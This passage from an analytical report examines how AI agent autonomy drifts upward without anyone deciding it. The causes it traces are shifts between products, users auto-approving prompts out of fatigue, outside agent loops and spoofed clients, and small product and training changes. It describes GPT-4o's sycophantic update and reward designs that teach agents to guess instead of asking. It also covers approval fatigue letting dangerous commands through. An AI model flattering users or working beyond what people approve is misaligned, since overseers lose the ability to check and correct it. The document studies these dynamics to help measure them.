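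Analysts should also be careful when people can move between groups. When a new user becomes experienced and starts to auto-approve more, the calculation records a change in mix, even though her behaviour has changed. Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex users into developers and others by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then charted each group's growth back to August 2025. Someone who wrote code in autumn 2025 but mainly drafted documents in that 30-day window counts as a non-developer throughout. Part of the faster growth among non-developers could come from existing users who changed what they do.

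### When coding work changes products

Coding has been moving from chat to agents. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in its API traffic, which includes Claude Code. A move like this changes both products' averages at once and can make them misleading.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 80 are done in chat and 20 in an agent product. Twenty of the chat tasks are coding tasks that then move to the agent product. The table gives invented autonomy scores on the five-point scale.

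| | Before | After the move, same delegation | After the move, more delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work in chat (60) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Coding work that moves (20) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Work already in the agent (20) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Chat average | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Agent average | 4.0 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Overall average | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.28 |

The coding tasks score above the chat average but below the agent average, so moving them from chat to the agent lowers both averages. In the last column, people also delegate more once they use the agent. Both products' averages still fall, even though the overall average rises and nobody delegates less. If the coding tasks had scored above both averages, moving them would have lowered the chat average and raised the agent's.

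In this case, a Kitagawa decomposition that treats the two products as its groups wrongly gives a mix effect of about +0.20 and a behaviour effect of about −0.12, as if people had become more cautious. Grouping by kind of work and following each kind across both products correctly gives a mix effect of zero and a behaviour effect of 0.2 × 0.4, or +0.08. Outsiders can't do this if a company publishes autonomy scores only by product.

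The size of the migration depends heavily on whether one counts users or tokens. In OpenAI's data for June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but Codex produced 16.5% of the tokens generated for individual users across Codex and ChatGPT. In organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. Among OpenAI's own staff, it produced 99.8%. The move among individual users would therefore barely change an average that weights each person equally, but would substantially change one weighted by tokens.

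Product names also don't reliably show whether someone is using an agent. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Work may therefore become more agentic within ChatGPT, or remain ordinary conversation after moving to Codex. Tool use is only a rough proxy for autonomy, but recording it alongside the product and the kind of work would help an analyst distinguish a switch between products from a change in what people delegate to AI.

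## Users who hand over more as they gain experience

Average autonomy can also rise because users change their habits. Someone who has watched an agent finish fifty jobs safely may not check the next one, even if the product, the model and her work have stayed the same. Growing trust and habit are the most plausible source of a rise in autonomy that no developer chose. The published data show clearly that experienced users behave differently from new ones, but they are much weaker evidence that experience caused the difference.

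### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In its February study, Anthropic grouped Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign that trust was building steadily. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

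Anthropic concluded that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. A more worrying explanation is that people pay less attention over time. They would then be turning off approval prompts because they no longer read them, and experienced users' more frequent interruptions would have some other cause.

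That cause could be one of several things. When Claude classified half a million interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Harder tasks also have more steps, so people may turn off the prompts because approving every step has become impractical, even if they don't trust the agent more.

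Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate. If users at every experience level stopped Claude after 1% of its actions, they would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 9% of nine-action turns, which matches Anthropic's figures without any change in vigilance. Measuring interruptions per action would remove this effect.

The two trends may describe different people. Suppose experienced users interrupt 12% of turns in sessions where they approve actions by hand, and 4.5% in auto-approved sessions. If 40% of turns are in auto-approved sessions, the overall rate is 9%, even though people are watching least where the agent has the most freedom. Readers could check this if Anthropic published the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

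Even that rate would miss people who watch without typing. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code activity logs from companies, classed 83% of the very longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But it measured supervision by the share of time the user was active, and user input ends a turn, so long turns score low almost by definition. It also could not distinguish an interruption from a user adding context. A better test would plant a harmless but obvious mistake in auto-approved sessions. If experienced users are monitoring, they should catch it at least as often as new users.

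### What developers report about their own attention

Both readings seem to be partly true. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, while 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 76.6% took more care over requests that looked risky (those to write, delete or gain higher privileges). One interviewee said reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

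*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that developers who grant AI more autonomy replace approval with other kinds of oversight. The study compared how much autonomy 203 developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how they approved seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. Granting more autonomy was not significantly linked to any of the safeguards studied, such as restricting what the agent can access.

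Developers might instead be shifting their attention from the agent's actions to the finished code. But among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Code review also can't undo a command that has already exposed a password.

These surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their results can't show whether habits changed. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. An average could therefore change substantially if the mix of developers changed.

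### Approving out of habit

In its August post on auto mode, Anthropic argued that manual review can become habitual. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. But plans may also give them more to disagree with, and even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved refusal.

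Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem because it used commands that people should have refused. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, without putting anything at risk. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

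Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%. This is the best evidence that repeated prompts reduce attention, but Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. Suppose half the testers early in a session are careful and catch 30%, while the other half click quickly and catch 4%. Together they catch 17%. If 95% of those who get past 50 prompts are quick clickers, the late figure is about 5%, even though nobody became less attentive. Giving every tester the same number of prompts and choosing the dangerous one at random would rule out this explanation.

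The experiment also covers only single sessions, whereas the rise in auto-approval happens over hundreds of sessions. A tester who stops reading by the fiftieth prompt may read carefully again the next day. Fatigue within a session could still have a lasting effect if it leads the user to turn the prompts off permanently. By June, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

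### Why experienced chat users delegate less

On Claude.ai, more experienced users handed over less. In February 2026, accounts at least six months old had a lower directive share than newer ones. According to PPC Land, users with these older accounts were 3.6 percentage points more likely than newer users to work through a task in several rounds and 3.4 points more likely to use Claude for learning. Anthropic had suggested the year before that experienced users might automate more, and it acknowledged that the new result counts against this.

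The two indicators measure different things. A programmer can let Claude run every command without approval and still send ten follow-up instructions, while someone who asks for a haiku makes a directive request but hands over very little. The starting points also differ, because Claude Code required approval by default during the February study, while an ordinary chat has few actions to approve. New Claude Code users who changed the setting could therefore only move toward more autonomy.

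Newcomers also bring different work to Claude.ai. The types of request with the newest users, on average, included haikus, sports scores and food for a party, which often need only one answer. Those with the longest-standing users included revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup, which invite several rounds of changes. Anthropic adjusted for such differences when it compared success rates, but the gap in directive requests is a difference between unadjusted averages.

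Experienced users may also move the work they want to delegate from chat to another product. For example, a user might do ten tasks in chat, five of them directive, and then move four of the directive ones to Claude Code. One of her six remaining chats would be directive, so the directive share of her chats would fall from 50% to 17%, although she would be delegating as much as before.

### Experience, calendar time and signup date

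Suppose a developer records the auto-approve rate for people who signed up in three different months. These figures are invented:

| Signed up in | Rate in January | Rate in April | Rate in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| April | | 22% | 28% |
| July | | | 24% |

Each group's rate rises by 6 points a quarter, which looks like learning. But the product and the models may also have changed over those months, and people who signed up in July may differ from those who signed up in January. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. Here, age is the time since signup, period is the calendar date, and a cohort is a group of people who signed up at the same time. The three are tied together, because

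time since signup = today's date − signup date

As a result, several explanations fit every number in the table exactly:

| Explanation | Effect of each quarter of experience | Effect of each calendar quarter | Effect of signing up a quarter later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, and bolder newcomers | +6 points | 0 | +2 points |
| Learning, and a changing product | +4 points | +2 points | 0 |
| A changing product, and more cautious newcomers | 0 | +6 points | −4 points |

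For example, the April group's rate in July is 28%. In the top row, this is the starting rate of 20% plus 6 points for one quarter of experience and 2 for the later signup. In the bottom row, it is 20% plus 12 points for two calendar quarters, minus 4 for the later signup. If the trends stayed linear, data on more users or more months would not help choose between the rows, because adding the same amount to the experience and signup effects and subtracting it from the calendar effect leaves every prediction unchanged.

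Bends and jumps in the rate are more informative. If every group's rate jumps in the same week, a product change is probably the cause. Learning is more likely if each group's rate levels off six months after signup, regardless of when the group signed up.

The Claude.ai comparison used a single week, one column of the first table. This removes calendar changes but cannot separate learning from differences between signup groups. A series that follows the calendar mixes all three. In data from Johnston and colleagues, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task that would take an experienced person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. Over the same months, models improved, people gained experience, and many new users joined.

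Anthropic measured experience with Claude Code in sessions instead of days. Experience therefore doesn't exactly track time since signup, because two people who signed up on the same day can have completed different numbers of sessions. But comparing users by session count also means comparing heavy users with light ones. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may well have treated the agent differently from the start.

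### The users who left

Survivorship bias arises when the people who remain differ from those who left. Imagine that 100 people try a programming agent. Twenty-five bold users auto-approve half their sessions, and 75 cautious users auto-approve a tenth, so the average is 20%. Only 15 of the bold users and 5 of the cautious ones reach 750 sessions. The average among those 20 is 40%, so the rate has doubled, as it did in Anthropic's data, although nobody in the example changed their behaviour.

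Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code makes this kind of selection plausible. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which people can have on the day they sign up. If novices also give up on the product more often, the remaining users will increasingly be experts, whose prompts set off more actions anyway.

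Anthropic could test whether users change with experience by looking up how often those who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50. If the rate was about 20%, they did change. If it was already close to 40%, most of the curve's rise comes from frequent auto-approvers being more likely to stay.

### Following the same people

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes submitted by AI agents on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Just over half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. These reviews were checks on finished code, not decisions about what an agent may do. But because the study follows the same people over time, it comes much closer to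 showing changed habits than comparing new users with experienced ones does.

In the same repositories, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Their comments on the agents' code fell from 1.0 per review in their earliest reviews to about 0.8 in their latest. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, since people whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely.

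Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens that argument. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. They tried to separate experience from calendar time with a regression for each reviewer. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers, and the date had one for 46%. But both increase over each reviewer's history, so the regression can separate them only if the person reviewed at an uneven pace.

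A developer studying its own agent could do better if it had each user's sessions in order and, for each one, the model and program version, the kind of work, the number of prompts shown, the permission setting and whether the user chose that setting.

Companies could separate learning from the other effects by giving employees access in random order. The groups would then be alike apart from their start dates, so the effect of signing up later should be zero. In the invented table, that would leave only the explanation with 4 points of learning per quarter. If colleagues teach each other, though, the estimate of learning will be too low.

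### Whose choice is a habit?

Turning off permission prompts is the user's choice, and often a reasonable one. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 57% were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or vendor because of experience or reputation. But designers decide how often the agent asks for permission, what the prompt shows and how easily users can turn it off with one click.

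*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 80 of them to users who had turned on automatic approval. It argues that excessive and uninformative approval prompts push people toward that setting. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

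Neither side therefore seems to have planned the habit, at least at first. But by March 2026 at the latest, Anthropic knew that frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", and it offered auto mode as a remedy, so any further rise in autonomy from the same habit is hard to call unplanned.

To measure how much the design of permission prompts contributes, a developer could randomly give some new users fewer prompts, each explaining the consequences of the action, and compare how many people in each group turn the prompts off. If far fewer people do so with the better prompts, much of what looks like growing trust is a reaction to the design of the prompts.

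## Loops and scaffolds built by outsiders

Autonomy can also rise because someone outside the company that developed a model writes software that keeps it working. A developer may sell a model that answers one request at a time, and a customer can use a short program to turn it into an agent that runs all night. The program's author chose to make the model more autonomous, but the developer may not have made any such decision and may have too little data to notice the change.

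### One loop, seen from both ends

A bookshop might use Claude through the API to handle refund requests. Its program sends the model a customer's email and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, sends back the result, and repeats until the model stops calling tools.

| Step | At the bookshop | What Anthropic receives or produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program sends the email, its instructions and the list of tools | First request |
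| 2 | | The model asks to look up order 4471 |
| 3 | The program searches the shop's database | Nothing |
| 4 | The program sends the whole exchange again, with the order details added | Second request |
| 5 | | The model asks to refund £18 |
| 6 | An assistant reads the case and clicks "approve", and the program pays | Nothing |
| 7 | The program sends the exchange again, adding that the refund went through | Third request |
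| 8 | | The model writes a reply to the customer |
| 9 | The program saves the reply for the owner to check that evening | Nothing |

If the bookshop removes the button in step 6, the agent pays refunds without anyone's approval. The three requests can stay the same word for word, and only the gap before the third one gets shorter. The owner could also stop checking replies in the evening, which would leave no trace in Anthropic's data.

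Each request repeats the earlier exchange, which can help join the three into one session, but many programs shorten long histories to save money, and helper agents often start with a new history. Anthropic has called for research across the industry on how to join requests reliably while protecting privacy.

### What 998,481 tool calls can show

Anthropic's February study covered 998,481 API tool calls. Claude scored the calls for autonomy and used the accompanying instructions and conversation history to judge how people supervised the agent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

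Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When staff checked samples by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates a forum receives text written by people, although none of them is directing it.

If this error becomes more common, it can hide a fall in human involvement. If h is the true share of calls with a human involved, and f is the chance that Claude wrongly labels one of the other calls as involving a human, the reported share is about h + f × (1 − h). With an invented f of 20%, a reported 73% means a true share of 66%. If f then rises to 40% because more agents process text written by people, the reported share would still be 73% when the true share had fallen to 55%.

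The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the calls. Anthropic can't see some reviews, such as the bookshop owner's evening check, so the share of agents whose work somebody eventually checks could be higher.

The study also found some of its highest autonomy scores in work that a program starts by itself. "Heartbeat checks", in which an agent runs at intervals to check whether a system is healthy, averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. The scaffold's timer starts these checks, so no person has to send a prompt. A new practice of this kind would be hard to spot early, because Anthropic's privacy rules exclude any group of tasks that only a few customers perform.

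### Can anyone tell whether an agent acted on its own?

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders cannot settle this question for any single action. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which every user is an AI agent. People set up these agents with instructions that other users can't see.

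Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that the observable features of a post cannot establish whether an agent wrote it on its own initiative or on its owner's instructions. They argue that for any post an agent wrote on its own initiative, the owner could have privately told it to write about that topic, in that style, at that time, and the result would have looked the same. They make an exception for responses to news events that come faster than a person could write and send instructions, because the agent probably acted by itself in those cases. A slower response could have either origin.

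The argument shows that both explanations are possible, but one may still be more likely than the other. Suppose that owners dictate 30% of posts, and that 40% of dictated posts but only 20% of the others mention the owner. A mention of the owner then raises the chance that a post was dictated from 30% to 46%. The main difficulty is that nobody outside Moltbook has a set of posts with known origins from which to estimate such rates.

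Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that agents with stronger credentials, such as a verified email address and a good reputation score, received 2.71 upvotes per post, compared with 1.73 for those with weaker ones, and were active in twice as many communities. But the comparison can't show which group is more autonomous, because the groups differ in how established and engaged they are, and an owner who verifies an email address may well dictate more posts than one who doesn't.

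With API traffic, unlike Moltbook, the model's developer receives the instructions. If an owner tells an agent to post a given text at 3 p.m., those words are in the request. The original argument therefore fails for much of this traffic, and Zerhoudi and colleagues say that access to the agents' instructions could partly solve the problem.

A developer can read an instruction but can't tell whether a person typed it or a program generated it, and can't see whether someone clicked "approve" between two requests. A person could have sent any request that an unattended program sends. But an analyst looking for drift needs to know whether the share of unattended work is rising, not whether a particular request was unattended. The timing of requests and a sample of cases with known supervision can help estimate that share, if the sample resembles the rest of the traffic.

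### OpenClaw and the flat-rate subscription

In 2026, outside agents became so expensive for developers that they changed their rules. The first dispute concerned tools that imitated Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, the open-source programming agent OpenCode sent Anthropic's servers labels that made its requests look like they came from Claude Code. This let its users run long automated jobs on a flat-rate subscription instead of paying for each token through the API.

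Anthropic blocked this in January. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said such tools created unusual traffic without the telemetry (automatic usage reports) that the company relies on to find faults (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

The imitation may have contaminated usage data, because an analyst who counts Claude Code sessions by the label on each request would also count OpenCode's overnight jobs. Anthropic's longest turns began to get shorter in mid-January, days after the block became public. The timing may be a coincidence, and the block would not have affected the figure if Anthropic measured turns through its own telemetry. The possible link is still worth checking, because a few very long jobs can move the 99.9th percentile of turn length.

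The second dispute involved OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running agents, sometimes around the clock. From 4 April, Claude subscriptions no longer covered it or similar tools. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." People could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what they used. For some, this cost up to 50 times as much as before, according to The Next Web (2026).

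Anthropic revised its plans several times afterwards:

- In May it announced a separate monthly credit for outside agent tools, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. The credit ranged from $20 to $200 depending on the plan.
- On 15 June, when the credit was due to start, the company paused the change. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that third-party apps "still" drew on subscription limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April rule.
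- On 7 October it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

OpenAI, by contrast, hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and in May it offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

Cherny's statement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not planned for continuous agents on flat-rate plans, though it is not conclusive, since the company also had a commercial reason to steer people toward its own products. His stated concern was computing capacity, not a lack of supervision. But once Anthropic had set a price for running OpenClaw on Claude, it could hardly call further use of that kind unplanned, because it knew what these agents did and chose to charge for them when it could have blocked them.

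The new rules also made the data harder to interpret. When a customer switches an agent from a subscription to the API, its work moves from one set of records to another. A chart of API traffic could therefore show a jump in autonomous work in April 2026 even if every agent did the same work as in March.

### From a one-line script to an official plugin

A practice that begins with users can also become part of the product. In 2025, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described a way to stop a programming agent from quitting early. A one-line script runs the agent repeatedly with the same prompt, restarting it each time it finishes. Huntley named it "Ralph Wiggum" after the dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. Tessl, which makes tools for people who build with agents, dates his description to May, while DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates the original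 script to July.

By late 2025, Cherny had turned the technique into an official Claude Code plugin, according to VentureBeat. When Claude tries to stop, the plugin feeds it the same prompt again, according to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page. The page lists 196,527 installations, although people may install a plugin and never use it.

AI-Assisted Software Development (2026), a guide to programming with agents, points out that the script gives Claude a fresh start on each pass, while the plugin keeps one session going. If a job takes ten passes of 12 minutes each, the script produces ten separate runs, and none of them appears in data on interactive use if the script starts Claude Code without an interactive session. The plugin may produce a single turn of 120 minutes, depending on whether Anthropic's measure counts a blocked attempt to stop as the end of a turn. A user who switches from the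 script to the plugin could therefore raise turn duration tenfold without giving the agent any more freedom.

Very few such turns would be enough to change Anthropic's best-known figure, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. Assume again that, among long turns, doubling the length halves the share that exceed it. If 10 turns in 10,000 last longer than 25 minutes, between 5 and 6 last longer than 45. Adding 4 or 5 looped turns of more than 45 minutes to every 10,000 would then raise the figure from 25 minutes to 45.

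Loops can't explain the whole rise. Anthropic's figure had been climbing steadily since the end of September, whereas VentureBeat places the technique's breakthrough in December and early January. Loops could have contributed to the end of the climb, but Anthropic did not name them among its possible causes. Anthropic could check whether they contributed by recalculating the figure without sessions that used the plugin.

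This practice became a deliberate product decision no later than the plugin's release. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes the instructions that someone at Anthropic wrote for the plugin: "The loop is designed to continue until the promise is GENUINELY TRUE." The "promise" is a statement that the task is complete, and Claude may not make it falsely, even if it believes it is stuck or has been running too long. Whoever wrote this plainly expected the agent to work longer without a person.

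Before the release, users built the loops themselves, and Anthropic did not plan any lasting rise they caused. Staff with authority over the product learned of the practice at some point before then and left it alone, so the time between their learning of it and the release counts as tolerated drift. No published source gives the date they learned of it. Releasing the plugin was also a narrower decision than changing the default, because the plugin affects only people who install it.

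### Is publishing an API already a decision?

A critic could reply that none of this was drift. Anthropic lets API customers give the model tools and publishes the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so it must expect people to build them. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by agent developers. A developer that leaves this decision to its customers has still made a choice about its product.

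The reply is right about responsibility. Anthropic made a deliberate product decision when it published an agent toolkit, so it can't plausibly call the existence of outside agents an accident.

Permission to build agents is weaker as an explanation for a rise, because something that stays the same can't by itself explain a change. If the API and its terms are the same in March as in January but agents run twice as long, the cause must be something else, such as a new scaffold or a better model. The critic's argument is also too broad. If permission to build agents counted as a decision in favour of everything people later build, no rise in API traffic could be unplanned, however much it surprised the company.

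Comparing actual usage with the developer's own forecasts would be a fairer test. Suppose that when a company released its toolkit, it expected continuous agents to make up 10% of API traffic within a year, and the actual share reached 30%. The first 10 points were expected, and the other 20 would count as unplanned until the company noticed them and chose how to respond. However, a company could make more of a rise look unplanned by forecasting too little or not forecasting at all.

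Since 20 November 2026, services have needed OpenAI's approval to pass on direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A company does not need approval merely for using a model within its own app, so the imaginary bookshop could still remove its approval button without asking OpenAI.

### Records that would separate the cases

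Developers could learn much more about outside scaffolds from records that they already hold or could ask customers to supply:

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Client identifier, naming the program that sent a request | Whether growth comes from outside software | One program can imitate another |
| Agent identifier, shared by all requests from one agent | How long an agent runs and how many steps it takes | Outside software has to supply it honestly |
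| Interval between the model's response and the next request | Which steps came too quickly for a person to decide | A slow tool looks like a person thinking |
| Growth in each client over time | Whether outside use rises while the first-party product stays flat | New prices and rules move users between clients |

Telemetry offers a partial check on client identifiers. Requests labeled as Claude Code but with no matching usage reports may come from an imitator, although some genuine users turn the reports off. Conversely, some people run Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, as The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports. Their agents may work for hours in Anthropic's program without sending any requests to its models.

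Agent identifiers would help most with joining requests into sessions. According to DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), OpenAI offers a related optional label, SafetyID, that lets it tell a service's end users apart without learning who they are. Without such a label, many people who share one access key look like a single caller. But one person can run several agents at once, so a user label doesn't identify each agent.

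Tracking of this kind also reduces privacy and trust. In July 2026, a researcher found a hidden marker in Claude Code that encoded where a user's traffic was going, and Anthropic called it an experiment, as Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reported. Customers would probably object less to an identifier they know about and can inspect.

Intervals between requests can be measured without a new label. If a request follows the previous response within half a second, no person can have read that response and approved the next step. The share of steps that ran without approval is therefore at least the share that followed this quickly. In the bookshop, removing the button might shorten the gap before the third request from 40 seconds to less than one second, and Anthropic would receive no other sign of the change.

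The time of day can also help estimate how much of an outside client's traffic is automated. Suppose that traffic started by people is a tenth as heavy at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m., and that one client's traffic at 4 a.m. is 55% of its 4 p.m. level. If automated agents run evenly through the day, they account for half of that client's 4 p.m. traffic, because 50% + 0.1 × 50% is 55%. This method doesn't require classifying individual requests, but it works only if the client's users live in roughly the same time zone.

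Comparing growth across clients gives the most direct evidence that scaffolds caused a rise. Suppose that over six months, quick steps per user stay at 40 a day in Claude Code but climb from 60 to 150 in outside clients that run the same models. A better model would probably have raised both figures, so the difference suggests that the outside software or its users changed. The heaviest users may have left Claude Code for the outside clients, so the analyst should follow the same accounts across both. The comparison becomes unreliable once the developer copies the outsiders' methods, as Anthropic did with its loop plugin, because the figure for the developer's own product then starts to rise for the same reason.

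## Optimisation and small decisions that add up to an unchosen result

People who build external loops want their agents to run for longer, but at an AI developer, autonomy can rise without anyone aiming for it. Staff may make many small changes to improve something else, such as retention (the share of users who keep coming back), or train the model toward a goal that happens to favour longer unattended work.

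### Twenty changes of 3%

Software companies often try out a change with an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. Suppose a team that runs a programming agent ships 20 changes in a year. One makes the agent retry a failed command before reporting it, and another merges three questions into one. Each of the 20 changes passes its test because it improves retention or the share of tasks completed, and each also lengthens the average stretch of unattended work by 3%.

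Twenty increases of 3% compound to 1.03²⁰, so unattended work has become about 81% longer, and a ten-minute average has grown to about 18 minutes.

No single test is likely to raise an alarm. The team is looking at retention and may not measure unattended time at all. If it does, the effect is hard to distinguish from chance because some people run agents for far longer than others. Say that the standard deviation across users is twice the average, and that each group has 10,000 users. The standard error of the percentage difference between the groups is then

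2 × √(2 / 10,000)

or about 2.8%. An ordinary significance test would detect a 3% rise less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 70,000 users in each group.

Even a detected rise of 3% looks harmless. Many companies block a change if it worsens an important measure by more than a set amount, but a 5% limit would let all 20 changes through. Each test also compares the new version with the one just before it, which already includes the earlier changes.

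A holdout group that skips all 20 changes is very useful, because comparing the first version with the last would almost certainly reveal the rise with only 500 users in each group. A company without a holdout group can add up the results of its old tests, including those that were not significant. If the estimates average 3%, the 20 effects sum to 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.13. The total rise is then between 41% and 131%, which is imprecise but clearly above zero. The sum will be wrong if the changes overlap, as when two of them remove the same question, or if their effects fade after the tests end.

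Small changes can add up to more unattended work even when some of them reduce it. Suppose a company considers 100 changes, half of which lengthen unattended work by 3% and half of which shorten it by 3%. If both kinds were equally likely to pass the retention test, they would roughly cancel out. But if 60% of the lengthening changes pass and only 40% of the shortening ones, the company ships 30 that lengthen unattended work and 20 that shorten it. Selecting changes for retention has then increased unattended work by 32%, without anyone measuring autonomy.

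In usage data, this would look like a slow climb with no sudden jump that could be dated, much like the effect of growing trust. Comparing new users from month to month can help distinguish the two. Product changes affect people from their first session, so each month's new users should start at a higher level than the previous month's. Trust takes time to build, so it should not raise that starting level if the new users are otherwise similar.

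Whether the 81% rise counts as drift depends on what the staff knew. If every test report listed the extra 3% and a manager approved each change anyway, the rise came from deliberate product decisions, even though nobody considered the total. If nobody measured or expected the effect, a lasting rise is unplanned drift.

### How training can select for fewer questions

Training can produce a similar result through its reward signals, the scores developers use to steer a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. The signals chosen and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

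Suppose a company gives its agent 1 point for a finished task and 0 for anything else. When an instruction is unclear, the agent can guess or ask. In automated training there is nobody to answer, so asking earns 0. If guesses are right 60% of the time, guessing earns an average of 0.6. The agent learns to guess, although a real user could have answered in ten seconds.

The company could discourage this by deducting L points for a wrong guess. If p is the chance of guessing right, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. That beats the 0 for asking whenever

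p > L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should guess however poor its chances, but with a penalty of 2 points it should guess only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. An engineer who lowers the penalty to raise the completion rate may not realise that this also makes the agent ask less.

Persistence can emerge in the same way. If extra attempts carry no penalty, trying again after an obstacle can only raise the expected reward, even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Rewarding user approval may not help, because users see the finished work but often don't see the risks the agent took to produce it.

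In usage data, the fall in questions would appear when a new model is introduced and could be mistaken for a gain in capability. To check, a developer could give the old and new models the same tasks with an essential detail missing. If the new model asks less often but its guesses are no better, capability doesn't explain the fall.

### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI has documented a case, involving sycophancy rather than autonomy, in which training for one purpose had an unwanted effect on behaviour. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

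The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

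In an invented example of how harmless changes can have this effect, the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the other signals score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Three changes each move 0.06 of the total weight from the main signal to the others.

| Changes included | Weight of main signal | Weight of other signals | Flattering answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
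| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| One | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
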